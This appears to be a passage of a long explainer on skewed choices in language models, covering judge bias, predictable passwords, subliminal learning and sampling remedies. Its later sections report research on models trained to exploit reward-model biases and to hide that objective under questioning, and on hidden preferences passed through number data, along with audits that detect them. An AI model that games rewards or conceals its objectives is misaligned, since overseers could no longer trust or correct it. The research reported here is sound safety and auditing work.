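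Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but goblins also became more common without them, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from one setting to the other. OpenAI also says the habit can reinforce itself when developers reuse a model's outputs as SFT examples and the next model learns to imitate them. The SFT data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and a further search found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were overused too.

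The company withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. A faulty reward can therefore affect the next model even after the developer removes it.

This is better evidence than the wedding story, because OpenAI examined the reward scores as well as the outputs. But it didn't report how much extra reward outputs received for mentioning creatures, or retrain a model without the Nerdy reward to see whether the goblin mentions disappeared. It also didn't explain whether human ratings contributed to that reward, so the case links a verbal habit to a reward signal that may have had nothing to do with raters.

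## When does a skewed choice do harm?

A chatbot that mentions goblins too often is a nuisance at worst, and many skews do even less damage. If someone needs a number for a party game, for example, 7 works just as well as 4. But a skew can be costly when a model guards a server or grades an essay. Four questions help tell such cases apart:

1. Does the task need unpredictability?
2. Does someone act on the choice, so that a bad one could cost them or others something?
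3. Do the options stand for people or their interests?
4. Do errors add up over many calls or many models?

| Case | Needs unpredictability | Someone acts on it | People or interests | Adds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number for one party game | No | No | No | No |
| The hero's name in a story | No | No | No | Yes |
| A password for a new database | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A score for an essay | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
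| One of several equally suitable people for a night shift | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If all four answers are no, developers can leave the skew alone. Otherwise they need to measure the harm, and a general measure of skew such as total variation distance (TV) may not capture it.

### Does the task need unpredictability?

West and Potts concede that number picking matters little, since programmers can get random numbers from Python. So they also tested two games in which a predictable player loses. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock loses to anyone who notices. In their version of hide-and-seek, the model hides in one of seven places each round and loses if the seeker looks there.

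The opponent was a program that read the model's probabilities for its next move and played the best reply. The table shows the results for the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The net score is the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors, net | Hide-and-seek, net | Rounds in which the seeker found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | +71.4 | 14.3% |
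| Base | −15.0 | +51.0 | 24.5% |
| Tulu SFT | −21.3 | +6.2 | 46.9% |
| Tulu DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 | 65.1% |
| Tulu, all stages | −33.6 | −33.6 | 66.8% |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 | 69.0% |

The seeker always looked in the place the model was most likely to choose, so the last column is roughly the average probability of that place across rounds. For Llama-Instruct that was 69 percent, nearly five times what it would be for a player choosing at random.

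In hide-and-seek, the SFT model scored about 45 points below the base model, and the DPO model scored another 36 points lower. The chat template may explain part of the first gap but not the second, so the preference stage probably made the model easier to find, although the ratings may not be the cause. The 8-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern, scoring +33.8 for the base model, −18.2 after SFT and −50.0 after DPO.

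In rock-paper-scissors, the tuned models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. The base models showed no such consistent pattern.

These scores overstate what an ordinary opponent could achieve, because the program could read the model's probabilities before every round, while a person would have to work out the pattern from the moves alone. West and Potts also suggest that predictability may be good for safety, because mixed strategies are most useful in competitive and sometimes deceptive settings. That is a reason to want some models to be bad at these games, but it doesn't help a user who needs an agent to bargain or stand guard.

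Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, tested a guard. They told three versions of Google's Gemini to choose one of four servers to inspect, with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't exploit the pattern. Each model made the choice 1,024 times in separate calls. An attacker who has watched the guard will go for the server it inspects least, so

attack success = 1 − (lowest inspection probability)

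A guard that chose evenly would let 75 percent of attacks through, which is the best possible result with four servers and one inspection. Gemini 3 Flash would let 96.6 percent through, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash would each let 99.9 percent through. Gemini 3.1 Pro divided nearly all its inspections between servers B and C, so an attacker could target A or D with almost no risk.

The harm from a skewed choice depends on the probability of the most likely option when a model is hiding, and of the least likely option when it is guarding, so these are the probabilities to check. Suppose a model picks three of four options a third of the time each and never picks the last. Its TV from uniform is 0.25. As a hider, it would be found 33 percent of the time instead of 25, a modest loss. As a guard, it would let every attack on the fourth server succeed.

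Gemini's base models aren't public, so the patrol test can't show what tuning contributed. For models whose base versions are public, Gu and colleagues compared the probabilities that the base and tuned versions assigned to the digits 0 to 9, with reasoning turned off. The tuned Olmo 3 Think assigned 69 percent to its most likely digit, while the base model assigned 14 percent to its own.

### Does someone act on the choice?

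Developers often use a language model to score other models' answers, and they may use the scores to choose between systems or select training data. If the judging model tends to give a 4 regardless of the answer, that bias introduces errors into these decisions.

The harm a skewed judge does depends on how people use its scores. A judge that adds one point to every answer's score still ranks the answers correctly, but it will let some weak ones pass a fixed threshold. If a judge gives nearly every answer the same score, it can't rank most of them.

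Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, tested whether a judge's bias shows up in the random numbers it generates. They asked five tuned models for random integers within the scoring scale and measured each integer's probability. When the models then judged real texts, the researchers lowered the logits of the numbers the models had overused and raised the others. If a judge with six possible scores had picked 5 half the time instead of a sixth of the time, the correction at full strength would cut the odds of a 5 against an unbiased score to a third of what they were.

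On a task of rating how similar two sentences are, the correction greatly improved one judge, Llama 3.1 8B. The rank correlation between its scores and people's scores rose from 0.07 to 0.14, and to 0.47 when the request for a random number came after the judging instructions. This suggests that the number a model favours depends on the task in its prompt. The average correlation over the five judges rose from 0.62 to 0.72, with Llama accounting for about four-fifths of the gain. Mistral 7B's correlation was 0.80 both before and after, so its number bias did almost no damage on this task.

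The method barely improved ratings of how helpful a chatbot's reply was. Four of the five judges gave most replies a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, although 4 was the most common human score. These models didn't overuse 3 when choosing numbers at random, so the correction made a score of 3 even more likely. A judge's default score can therefore have a different cause from its bias in choosing random numbers, perhaps a tendency to avoid the top score.

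The random numbers themselves are also open to some doubt. Llama favoured the highest score, and Gemma 2 9B favoured both ends of the scale, whereas the small tuned models in Ansari's study almost never chose an endpoint. Asato and colleagues also rescaled the probabilities of the number tokens to add up to one, which can hide cases where the model gave those tokens little probability in total.

Asato and colleagues did not test base models, but *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges before and after alignment training. The training increased the bias toward certain scores, yet the aligned judges still agreed better with the correct scores overall. Switching to a base model to avoid the bias would therefore usually make the judging worse.

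*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) similarly found that judges differed in which scores they gave most often, that more capable judges' scores changed less when the prompt changed, and that some of the prompt changes that shifted scores improved the results. So a developer should compare a judge's scores with human ones before deciding that its most common score is a problem.

### Do the options stand for people or interests?

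When the options are people, a skew can be unfair even if every individual choice is defensible. A manager who uses a model to pick one of four equally suitable workers for a night shift has no grounds to object to any single pick. But if the model keeps picking the oldest worker, that worker has grounds to object to the pattern.

*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes choices of this kind in a benchmark of 200 tasks, half of them with images. The researchers told seven models, including GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose at random, and ran each task 50 times at temperature 1.

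In a category called social identity, the options that won almost every time were labels rather than people. Every model overwhelmingly chose the item marked "Recommended". Nearly all preferred a "90% success rate" to a "10% failure rate", though the odds are the same. Most also favoured an item with only one left in stock, while price tags had much less effect. These choices still affect people, because a seller could add the right label and win sales from a competitor with an equally good product.

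The choices between people varied more. The models picked firefighters, elderly people and young girls more often than others, but the pattern differed from model to model. Position could explain part of this preference, since the models also tended to favour the centre, right and top of a layout. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to show the same people in every position and check whether the preference follows the person. The study included no base models, so it can't show whether the preferences came from tuning.

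Some biases about people are clearly present before any tuning. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, measured how Llama 3 8B responds to African American English and Standard American English. They put tweets in each dialect into sentences such as "He says '…'. He is" and calculated the probability of various personality traits as the next word. For tweets translated to have the same meaning in both dialects, the association score for a trait is the average of

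ln[P(trait | African American English) / P(trait | Standard American English)]

A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference, and a score of 0.1 means the trait is about 10 percent more likely after African American English. Because the test never mentions race, it can detect a bias that direct questions would miss.

The base model associated very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with Standard American English. Barnhart and colleagues trained it on Anthropic's preference data about helpful and harmless replies, using DPO and two other preference methods. The overall pattern barely changed with any method, and in some cases the bias grew. Three passes through the data instead of one made little difference. To test whether training on African American English would reduce the bias, the researchers also used GPT-3.5 Turbo to translate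 74,806 of the preference examples into that dialect, but the overall pattern persisted. In a separate test with tweets that didn't match in meaning, nearly every model associated less prestigious jobs with African American English.

SFT before DPO made the associations harder to shift. The average change in trait scores was 0.053 with SFT and 0.175 without it. Meta's own tuned version of Llama 3 came closer to treating the two dialects alike, but it had a different bias, associating most traits, good and bad, with Standard American English.

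The theory of preference training would predict this resistance to change. Answers with equal rewards should keep their relative probabilities, and ratings of general helpfulness give little information about dialect. Different preference training might still reduce the bias. Even the translated examples in the study were about general helpfulness and harmlessness, not about treating the two dialects alike, and the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters. The scores also measure word associations in tweets, not decisions about people. Still, a company that used such a model to screen job applicants would have good reason to test for the bias, whichever training stage it came from.

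### Do errors add up?

Random errors tend to cancel out over many choices, but a consistent skew accumulates. Suppose a model assigns support tickets to two equally good teams and picks the first team 60 percent of the time. The skew would be hard to notice after ten tickets. After 1,000, the first team will have about 100 more than its fair share of 500, while chance alone would typically cause a difference of about 16.

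A skew that changes with the wording may cancel out in the total but still harm someone who uses only one wording. In Zheng and colleagues' coin-toss task, GPT 5.1 chose heads 84 percent of the time in English but 54 percent in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always chose tails in English, Chinese and Spanish, and mostly heads in French. An average over languages would hide much of this, but an English speaker who bet on heads with Claude would still almost always lose.

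Using several models helps only if their skews differ. In Asato and colleagues' random-number test, Llama leaned toward the highest score while Qwen and Mistral often leaned toward 1, so averaging the three judges' scores might remove some of the bias. On the helpfulness task, however, four of the five judges had the same default score of 3, so averaging would preserve it. Similarly, a user who switched between the 105 models in Parikh's study when asking for a tree would still nearly always get an oak.

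In creative work, the harm may be visible only across many readers. West and Potts asked people to compare four-line poems by the 70-billion-parameter base model and two tuned ones. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests, but the tuned models wrote the most pleasant ones and won three of the four contests for overall preference. A reader who wants one poem is probably better off with a tuned model, while a magazine that publishes hundreds might find the tuned models' poems too alike. This evidence is limited, because each contest included only five poems per model.

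### Can a random number generator solve the problem?

For many explicit requests, such as picking a random server or number, a model can call a program that makes the choice, so any bias of its own, such as favoring 7, no longer matters. The program's choices must actually be random, though. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code, and the models correctly called a random-number function. But the function kept returning the same results, probably because the environment restarted it from a fixed seed (the starting value that determines the sequence) each time. Telling the models to set the seed from the current time largely fixed this, although Gemini 2.5 didn't always follow the instruction.

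A random generator does not help with choices that should depend on what the model has read. An essay's score should reflect the essay, and a random score would be worse than a biased one. A lottery for the night shift is fair only if the candidates are equally suitable, and somebody has to establish that first.

Skewed choices are hardest to fix when nobody notices them. When Gu and colleagues asked Gemini models to write a multiple-choice question with its answer, the correct answer was usually C. The request didn't mention randomness, so there was no obvious reason for the user or the model to use a random number generator. But a student who noticed the pattern could do well by always guessing C, without knowing the subject.

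Passwords are a more serious example. The security firm Irregular, in *Vibe Password Generation*, reports that coding agents sometimes make up passwords while building software instead of using a secure generator. These passwords look strong, so users may never notice the weakness. TechSpot reports that a batch of 50 passwords from Claude Opus 4.6 contained only 30 different ones. Of the 20 duplicates, 18 were the same string, so an attacker who tried that string first would have guessed more than a third of the batch. Gizmodo reports that Irregular found similar patterns in code on GitHub, which suggests that some of these passwords are in use. According to the OECD's *AI-Generated Passwords Found Predictable and Insecure, Experts Warn* (2026), experts advise people to replace them.

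PINs have the same weakness. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly gave the same four-digit PIN. Fifty fair draws from the 10,000 possible PINs would have only about a 12 percent chance of containing any repeat. The paper describes most of the other models as nearly uniform, with entropy above 87 percent of the maximum. That can't be right, because even 50 different PINs would reach only 42 percent. The other models may well be safer, but showing that would take far more than 50 draws.

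## Can a harmless quirk point to a deeper fault in training?

A harmless quirk can sometimes point to a deeper fault in training. A skew that nobody rewarded on purpose shows that training changed the model in a way its developers weren't checking for, and whatever caused it may have caused other changes too. One example is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. According to OpenAI, the habit appeared subtly, unlike bugs that cause a sudden drop in a test score. Staff first measured it while looking into user complaints that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, because a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in the check. The word was harmless, but investigating it eventually led OpenAI to a faulty reward.

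A preference for 7 is a weaker clue, because almost every tuned model has one.

### A proposal to train for indifference

*Calibrating indifference* proposes using arbitrary choices to test whether training went well. It borrows from classical test theory, which psychologists use to separate signal from noise in test scores. For a chatbot, the signal is behaviour that people would endorse on reflection. The rest is either systematic error, such as flattery, or noise, meaning features that accompanied highly rated answers by coincidence.

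Suppose a model works its fondness for owls into an essay without affecting the essay's usefulness. The post argues that training has a 50 percent chance of rewarding this pattern. Over many comparisons, the wins and losses should mostly cancel out. But the post suggests that if a model has enough stray preferences, training will select the ones that stay hidden.

The author concedes that this is usually not very concerning, because ordinary training should remove large quirks. The exception is a strong preference that no test reveals. The author gives the hypothetical example of an AI that would sacrifice a billion people to save one owl, but is never asked about owls.

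The proposed test uses requests for which a model should have no preference, such as putting words in random order or giving a random integer from 0 to 99 without a tool. If a model behaves randomly wherever it should, that might indicate it didn't pick up stray preferences in training. Developers could also train for this by rewarding a model when many of its answers, taken together, are close to uniform. Alternatively, when raters find two answers equally good, developers could train the model to give each one half the time. A KL penalty doesn't do this, because it pulls the model back toward its behavior before fine-tuning.

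The test assumes that a model's preferences affect its arbitrary choices. For example, a model that prefers owls would pick different numbers from one that doesn't. There is experimental evidence for this.

### How a preference can travel through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard replies that contain anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student never receives the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it sometimes names cats far more often than before fine-tuning.

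Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and for some animals in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Skills can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated requests. A student built on a different base model didn't improve, scoring 9.5 percent compared with 9.3 percent for a control.

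Transfer seems to depend most on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, training such a student on the teacher's outputs moves it in a direction aligned with the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. They found no transfer between models with independently chosen initial weights.

Later work suggests that shared weights make the effect much stronger but aren't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students on numbers from teachers that favoured an animal, and control students on numbers from unbiased models. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every control to name the animal, and the median gain among those students.

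| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |

These are small base models. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting text. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of sampled numbers, sharing a model with the teacher gave no consistent advantage.

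Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in roughly one direction, and adding that shift to a model, as a "steering vector", produces much the same preference. A student trained to imitate the teacher's numbers learns a similar shift, which also changes what it says about animals. Undoing the student's shift along this direction removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, adding the vector didn't produce the preference, and none of those preferences passed to the student. The vector's effect on numbers depends on the model, which would explain why transfer between models is weak.

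The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters, and found that transfer was strongest when this set was neither too small nor too large. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. Before training, a Qwen model named wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it named them in 50.4 percent with the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9 percent without a system prompt.

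Nief and colleagues found no transfer when they fine-tuned all of the model's parameters, and concluded that the effect is an artifact of LoRA. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when they did the same with a small Pythia model, so that conclusion doesn't hold for every model.

### Would a uniformity test notice the owls?

These experiments show that an unrelated preference can leave a trace in the numbers a model generates, but not that the trace makes those numbers less uniform.

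Suppose a model picks 7 with probability 0.46 and each of the other nine digits with probability 0.06. Its total variation distance from uniform is 0.36. It then acquires a preference for owls, which happens to move 0.04 of its probability from 7 to 3. The distance falls to 0.32, so the change would count as an improvement on this test. To detect the preference, a researcher would have to compare the model with a version that lacks it.

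The frequencies of individual numbers may not contain the trace. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes an experiment by Zur and colleagues in which raising the probability of "owl" also raised that of "087", the kind of link a count could reveal. But Schrodi and colleagues attributed the transfer to a small set of positions where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) similarly found that five tokens carried about 67 percent of the measured owl signal in an average sequence.

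Tang and colleagues tested how much of the preference the number frequencies alone could transmit. They replaced the numbers in the training sequences with independent random draws that matched the frequencies of the teacher's first numbers. Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the original preference, but OLMo students acquired only 5 to 36 percent. In earlier experiments on larger tuned models, shuffling the numbers across replies sharply reduced the transfer, even though their overall frequencies stayed the same. A test that asks for one number at a time could therefore miss much of the signal in the models people use.

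The training proposal has a similar weakness. *Calibrating indifference* suggests that rewarding uniform choices would remove a hidden preference for owls. But a model without that preference doesn't choose uniformly either, so training toward uniformity needn't undo the preference's effects. The model might learn to choose uniformly when asked for numbers and still favour owls elsewhere.

### A model whose quirks had a common cause

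Marks and colleagues built a model in which harmless quirks came from one underlying fault, and asked other researchers to find that fault. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B and released the resulting model.

Researchers first trained a model on synthetic documents describing 52 fictional biases in reward models. According to the documents, reward models favour chocolate in recipes, country populations in parentheses, unnecessary decimal places and film recommendations, among other things.

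The researchers next used DPO to train the model on pairs of answers in which the chosen answer exploited more of the biases than the rejected one. They held out five biases by removing every example in which any of them applied. After DPO, the model exploited the held-out biases more often too. The documents had described these biases, but the model had not been trained on examples of exploiting them, so it had apparently learned a general tendency to do what reward models score highly. SFT on the high-reward answers produced less of this generalization.

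Finally, they used DPO to teach the model not to reveal its objective when questioned. Confessions fell to nearly zero, but the model kept exploiting the biases as often as before.

United Nations University's *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives* summarizes the original audit. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. Sparse autoencoders helped the successful teams trace the model's internal activity to the training documents about reward-model biases. Searching the training data by meaning also worked in some cases. The fourth team, which could only query the model through an interface, failed.

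The outputs alone contain clues. For *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) had an ordinary copy of Llama 3.3 review the replicated model's answers. The reviewer had no information about the fictional biases, but it flagged 46.1 percent of the answers that exploited one and only 1.7 percent of those that didn't. Flagging an answer as strange is easier than working out why the model gave it, though. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an automated investigator with access to the original model's internals found the model's hidden goal 42 percent of the time.

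Sheshadri and colleagues also found a single internal feature that activated when their model quoted populations, added decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote. The same feature responded to the documents about biases, as we would expect if the quirks shared a mechanism. In the original Llama model, however, it responded mainly to technical and scientific text. The researchers weren't sure that finding the feature would have helped an auditor.

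This is good evidence that trivial quirks can share a single cause that also affects behaviour outside the training examples. It doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary models, because the researchers planted both the fault and the documents that explained it.

The documents may also have made the fault easier to find than one that arose naturally. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an automated investigator examined 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. With its best tool, it identified up to 86.6 percent of the behaviours that models had learned from documents. The same tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. A quirk that a model picks up from rewards or from another model's answers is probably more like the behaviours learned from conversations.

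### What does failing a uniformity test show?

A test is informative only if sound and faulty models tend to get different results. In Ansari's 15 pairs of base and tuned models, every tuned model was less uniform than its base model, and nobody has suggested that all 15 tuned models have a serious fault.

Suppose 10 percent of tuned models have a hidden fault, and that 98 percent of the faulty models and 95 percent of the sound ones fail a uniformity test. Among the models that fail, the share with a fault is

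(0.10 × 0.98) / (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.103

The test raised the probability of a fault from 10 percent to 10.3 percent. If a more specific sign appeared in 40 percent of faulty models and 2 percent of sound ones, finding it would raise the probability from 10 percent to 69 percent, even though most faulty models don't show it.

On the same assumptions, passing the uniformity test would lower the probability of a fault to about 4 percent, but only if the developer hasn't trained the model to pass. A few thousand examples of evenly spread random numbers might be enough to correct the answers without changing whatever caused the skew. Concealment training in the audit experiment similarly removed the confessions but left the behaviour in place.

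Relatively even number choices did not guarantee a clean training signal in GPT-5.4. Its numbers were by far the most varied of the six models that Jang and colleagues tested, yet it also had the goblin habit. One model is weak evidence, though, and the version and settings they tested may have differed from those that produced the habit.

### Which quirks are worth investigating?

A change between two checkpoints is more informative than a skew in one model, because the comparison removes whatever the two have in common. If five versions of a model all answer 7 when asked for a favourite number, there is little to investigate. But if the next version answers 3, the developer can list what was new in its training and test each item. The cause may still be harmless, such as a new batch of examples.

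A skew that follows the topic is another useful sign. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the acquired preference was mostly confined to the target animal and was much stronger when the prompt asked about preferences than in unrelated contexts. An auditor could therefore ask for random choices among companies or countries as well as numbers. If a model picks evenly from ten letters but nearly always picks the same company from a shuffled list of ten, it can choose evenly, so something about that company must matter. It might only be the company's fame, which the auditor could check by including other well-known names. The auditor should also test with the system prompts that real users get, since the preference for wolves mostly disappeared under a different system prompt.

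The most direct evidence is a match between a quirk and a bias in the reward model, which a developer can look for with paired edits. If several unrelated quirks all raise the reward model's score, a fault in the reward is a better explanation than coincidence. The developer still needs to check each match by hand. When OpenAI looked for other overused creatures, for example, most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate. Outsiders usually can't run this test on a commercial chatbot because they don't have its reward model.

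Researchers can also look for a hidden preference in the training data. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Hu and colleagues optimized a prompt to recover a teacher model's trait from data the teacher had generated. Unlike a measure of uniformity, this method can identify the preference.

These experiments don't show whether number skew predicts misbehaviour. *Calibrating indifference* reports no experiment, and none of the 13 tool configurations in *AuditBench* was designed to measure arbitrary choices. But the 56 *AuditBench* models are public, so researchers could calculate each one's distribution over numbers and compare it with those of several control copies trained only on ordinary conversations. If the models with hidden behaviours differed from the controls no more than the controls differed from one another, their number choices would not help find the fault.

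## How can a skew be removed?

A user can often avoid a skew without changing the model, by letting a program make the choice or by asking for several answers and picking one at random. People who run the model themselves can also adjust the sampler, and developers can retrain the model. More access doesn't always give a better result, since the best remedy for a skewed random number requires no access to the model's workings.

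### Let a program choose

Ansari advises users of closed models to draw the number with an external generator and pass the result to the model. For a story, a program could pick a name at random from a long list and put it in the prompt. This takes almost no extra work, and the draw is as fair as the generator. But someone has to supply the options, which is easy for numbers and much harder for plots.

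*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2026) objects that a model still can't sample by itself if it has to call a program for a random number. That matters to researchers studying what models can do, but not to someone who just wants a fair draw.

### Ask for several answers

In verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for several answers and a probability for each, and a program draws one of them according to those probabilities. For example, a model that nearly always answers 7 might list 7 at 0.3, 3 at 0.25, 4 at 0.25 and 8 at 0.2, so the user would get 7 in only 30 percent of draws. This can work because models can often describe a distribution that they fail to sample from. If the model makes the final pick itself, its usual preference can return.

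*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, reports that verbalized sampling increases diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and that more capable models benefit more.

The stated probabilities may not be the reason verbalized sampling helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with simply asking for all the answers. On simple questions with up to 100 answers each, the plain request achieved 92.4 percent coverage with Llama 8B and 92.8 percent with GPT-4o, while the original verbalized sampling prompt achieved 89.3 and 77.6 percent. Most of GPT-4o's shortfall seems to come from putting the instruction in the system prompt, because a plain request there scored only 76.3 percent. However, coverage measures how complete a list is, so this test can't show whether the probabilities make a single draw fairer.

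### Have the model write its own seed

A model that can't call a program can write a random string and work out its choice from that. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) lets the model decide how to do this. One method models came up with is to add up the character codes and take a remainder. To pick a day of the week, a model might write "kT4". The codes are 107, 84 and 52, which add up to 243, and dividing by 7 leaves a remainder of 5. If Monday is 0, the choice is Saturday.

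Adding many characters together can cancel out moderate biases. Suppose the characters are independent and the remainder from character i has a total variation distance (TV) of dᵢ from uniform. For a prime number of options M, the TV of the final choice is at most

½ √(M − 1) × (2d₁) × (2d₂) × … × (2dₙ)

With seven options and 16 characters, each 0.3 from uniform, the bound is about 0.0003. It shrinks as characters are added only if most of their distances from uniform are below 0.5.

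Misaki and Akiba asked five models to choose among two, three or nine options with given probabilities. They measured the error by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. When the models wrote a string before choosing, the error fell in 24 of 25 settings. For GPT-4o with nine unequally likely options, it fell from 0.290 to 0.034.

But the strings are themselves skewed. Guo and colleagues had six models write 1,000 strings each from the 95 printable characters. None used the characters evenly, and Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of them. Uneven use doesn't necessarily spoil the sum, but repetition can, because characters that are always the same add no randomness. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, often began its strings with "K7mP9xQ2".

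Their correction uses two strings. The model shuffles each one and compares them position by position, writing 1 if the first string's character has the higher code and 0 otherwise. The resulting digits form a binary fraction. For example, 0, 1, 1 gives 3/8, or 0.375, which falls in the fourth tenth of the range and so picks 4 from the numbers 1 to 10. If the model overuses "#", it should do so in both strings, so neither has an advantage. Ties count as 0, which leaves a small bias:

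P(1) = (1 − γ) / 2

Here γ is the probability that the two characters match. If that is 4 percent, a 1 comes up 48 percent of the time.

Guo and colleagues tested five models on five continuous distributions. The two-string method came closest to the target in 24 of the 25 model-distribution pairs, as measured by the largest gap between cumulative shares. In another test, Qwen3.5-9B had to write multiple-choice questions with the correct answer in a random position. It put the answer at C 64 percent of the time when asked directly, 38 percent with one string and 25 percent with two.

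The symmetry argument assumes that the two strings are independent, but the model can see the first string when it writes the second. On the uniform distribution, Claude Opus 4.6's largest gap was 0.342 with its original strings, 0.137 after shuffling, and 0.055 with program-generated strings. Program-generated strings gave the smallest gap in every setting of this comparison, so the method is mainly useful when no generator is available. It also uses many extra tokens, and Guo and colleagues warn against using it for cryptographic keys or security tokens.

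### Eight strategies for naming characters

Character names are harder to draw at random because a name has to suit the story. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared eight strategies on 20 models, using 44,782 stories. For these stories they devised the Slop Ratio, the probability that two characters share a name. The table shows each strategy's average change in the Slop Ratio from a baseline of about 0.070, and the share of characters whose first name appears in a civil register.

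| Strategy | Change in collision probability | Registered names, English | Registered names, German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name characters freely | – | 52% | 43% |
| Tell the model to avoid clichéd names | +0.011 | 46% | 42% |
| Ban its 20 most common names | −0.051 | 20% | 9% |
| Write with placeholders, then add names | −0.043 | 39% | 37% |
| Have a reviewer request changes to overused names | −0.060 | 38% | 21% |
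| Placeholders with verbalized sampling | −0.062 | 43% | 39% |
| The same, with a tracker | −0.065 | 44% | 37% |
| The same, with a strict tracker | −0.067 | 44% | 42% |

A general instruction to avoid clichés made no significant difference. Listing forbidden names in the prompt moved some of the repetition to new names. Gemma 3 27B replaced Tiber with Hemlock. Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters, used Zorvath 78 times in about 200 stories. Across 19 models, excluding Llama, collisions between names that hadn't been among a model's favourites rose from 0.2 to 1.4 percent.

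The total collision probability fell from 7.3 to 1.6 percent under the bans, so the paper goes too far in concluding that they merely displace the repetition. A clearer drawback is that the names became stranger. The share of registered names fell by more than half in English, Spanish and German, and from 76 to 41 percent in French.

The model proposes five sets of names, each with a stated probability, and a program called the tracker chooses among them. The tracker scores each name by its share of the characters in the model's ordinary stories or in the current run, whichever is higher. It then weights each set by multiplying its stated probability by exp(−10 × the set's total score). Suppose a story has one character, and the model proposes Elara with probability 0.5 and Maren with 0.1. If Elara's score is 0.18 and Maren's is zero, their weights are 0.083 and 0.1, so Maren becomes the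 more likely choice. The strict version rejects any set containing a name that scores 0.02 or more and takes the most probable remaining set. If none remains, it uses the set with the lowest total score.

The strict tracker cut the mean collision probability from 7.3 to 0.4 percent. Placeholders with verbalized sampling had already brought it down to 0.8 percent before any tracking. Placeholders alone achieved about 70 percent of that reduction, so choosing names separately from writing the story may account for much of the improvement. The tracker adds memory, without which Elara remained Qwen 3.5 9B's most common name throughout a run of 209 stories, at 9 to 12 percent of characters.

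The 0.4 percent figure is based on full names. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared only the first part of each name, the strict tracker's figure was 1.0 percent and the reviewer's was 1.1 percent. Around 40 percent of the names the tracker chose had more than one part, compared with 3 to 5 percent of the models' ordinary choices, so some of the apparent variety came from surnames.

The strict tracker used 3.3 times as many tokens per story as ordinary generation, and the ban used 1.3 times as many. Three readers, one of them the paper's first author, compared 44 pairs of stories and showed no significant preference between the strict tracker's stories and ordinary ones. This test was too small to rule out a loss of quality. The study also doesn't show that the plots became more varied.

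### Adjust the sampler

Anyone who controls the sampler can raise the temperature, but this does little for a strong skew. Suppose a model gives one valid answer a probability of 0.98 and another 0.02, a ratio of 49 to 1. At temperature T, the ratio becomes 49 to the power of 1/T:

| Temperature | Ratio | Probability of the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 to 1 | 98% |
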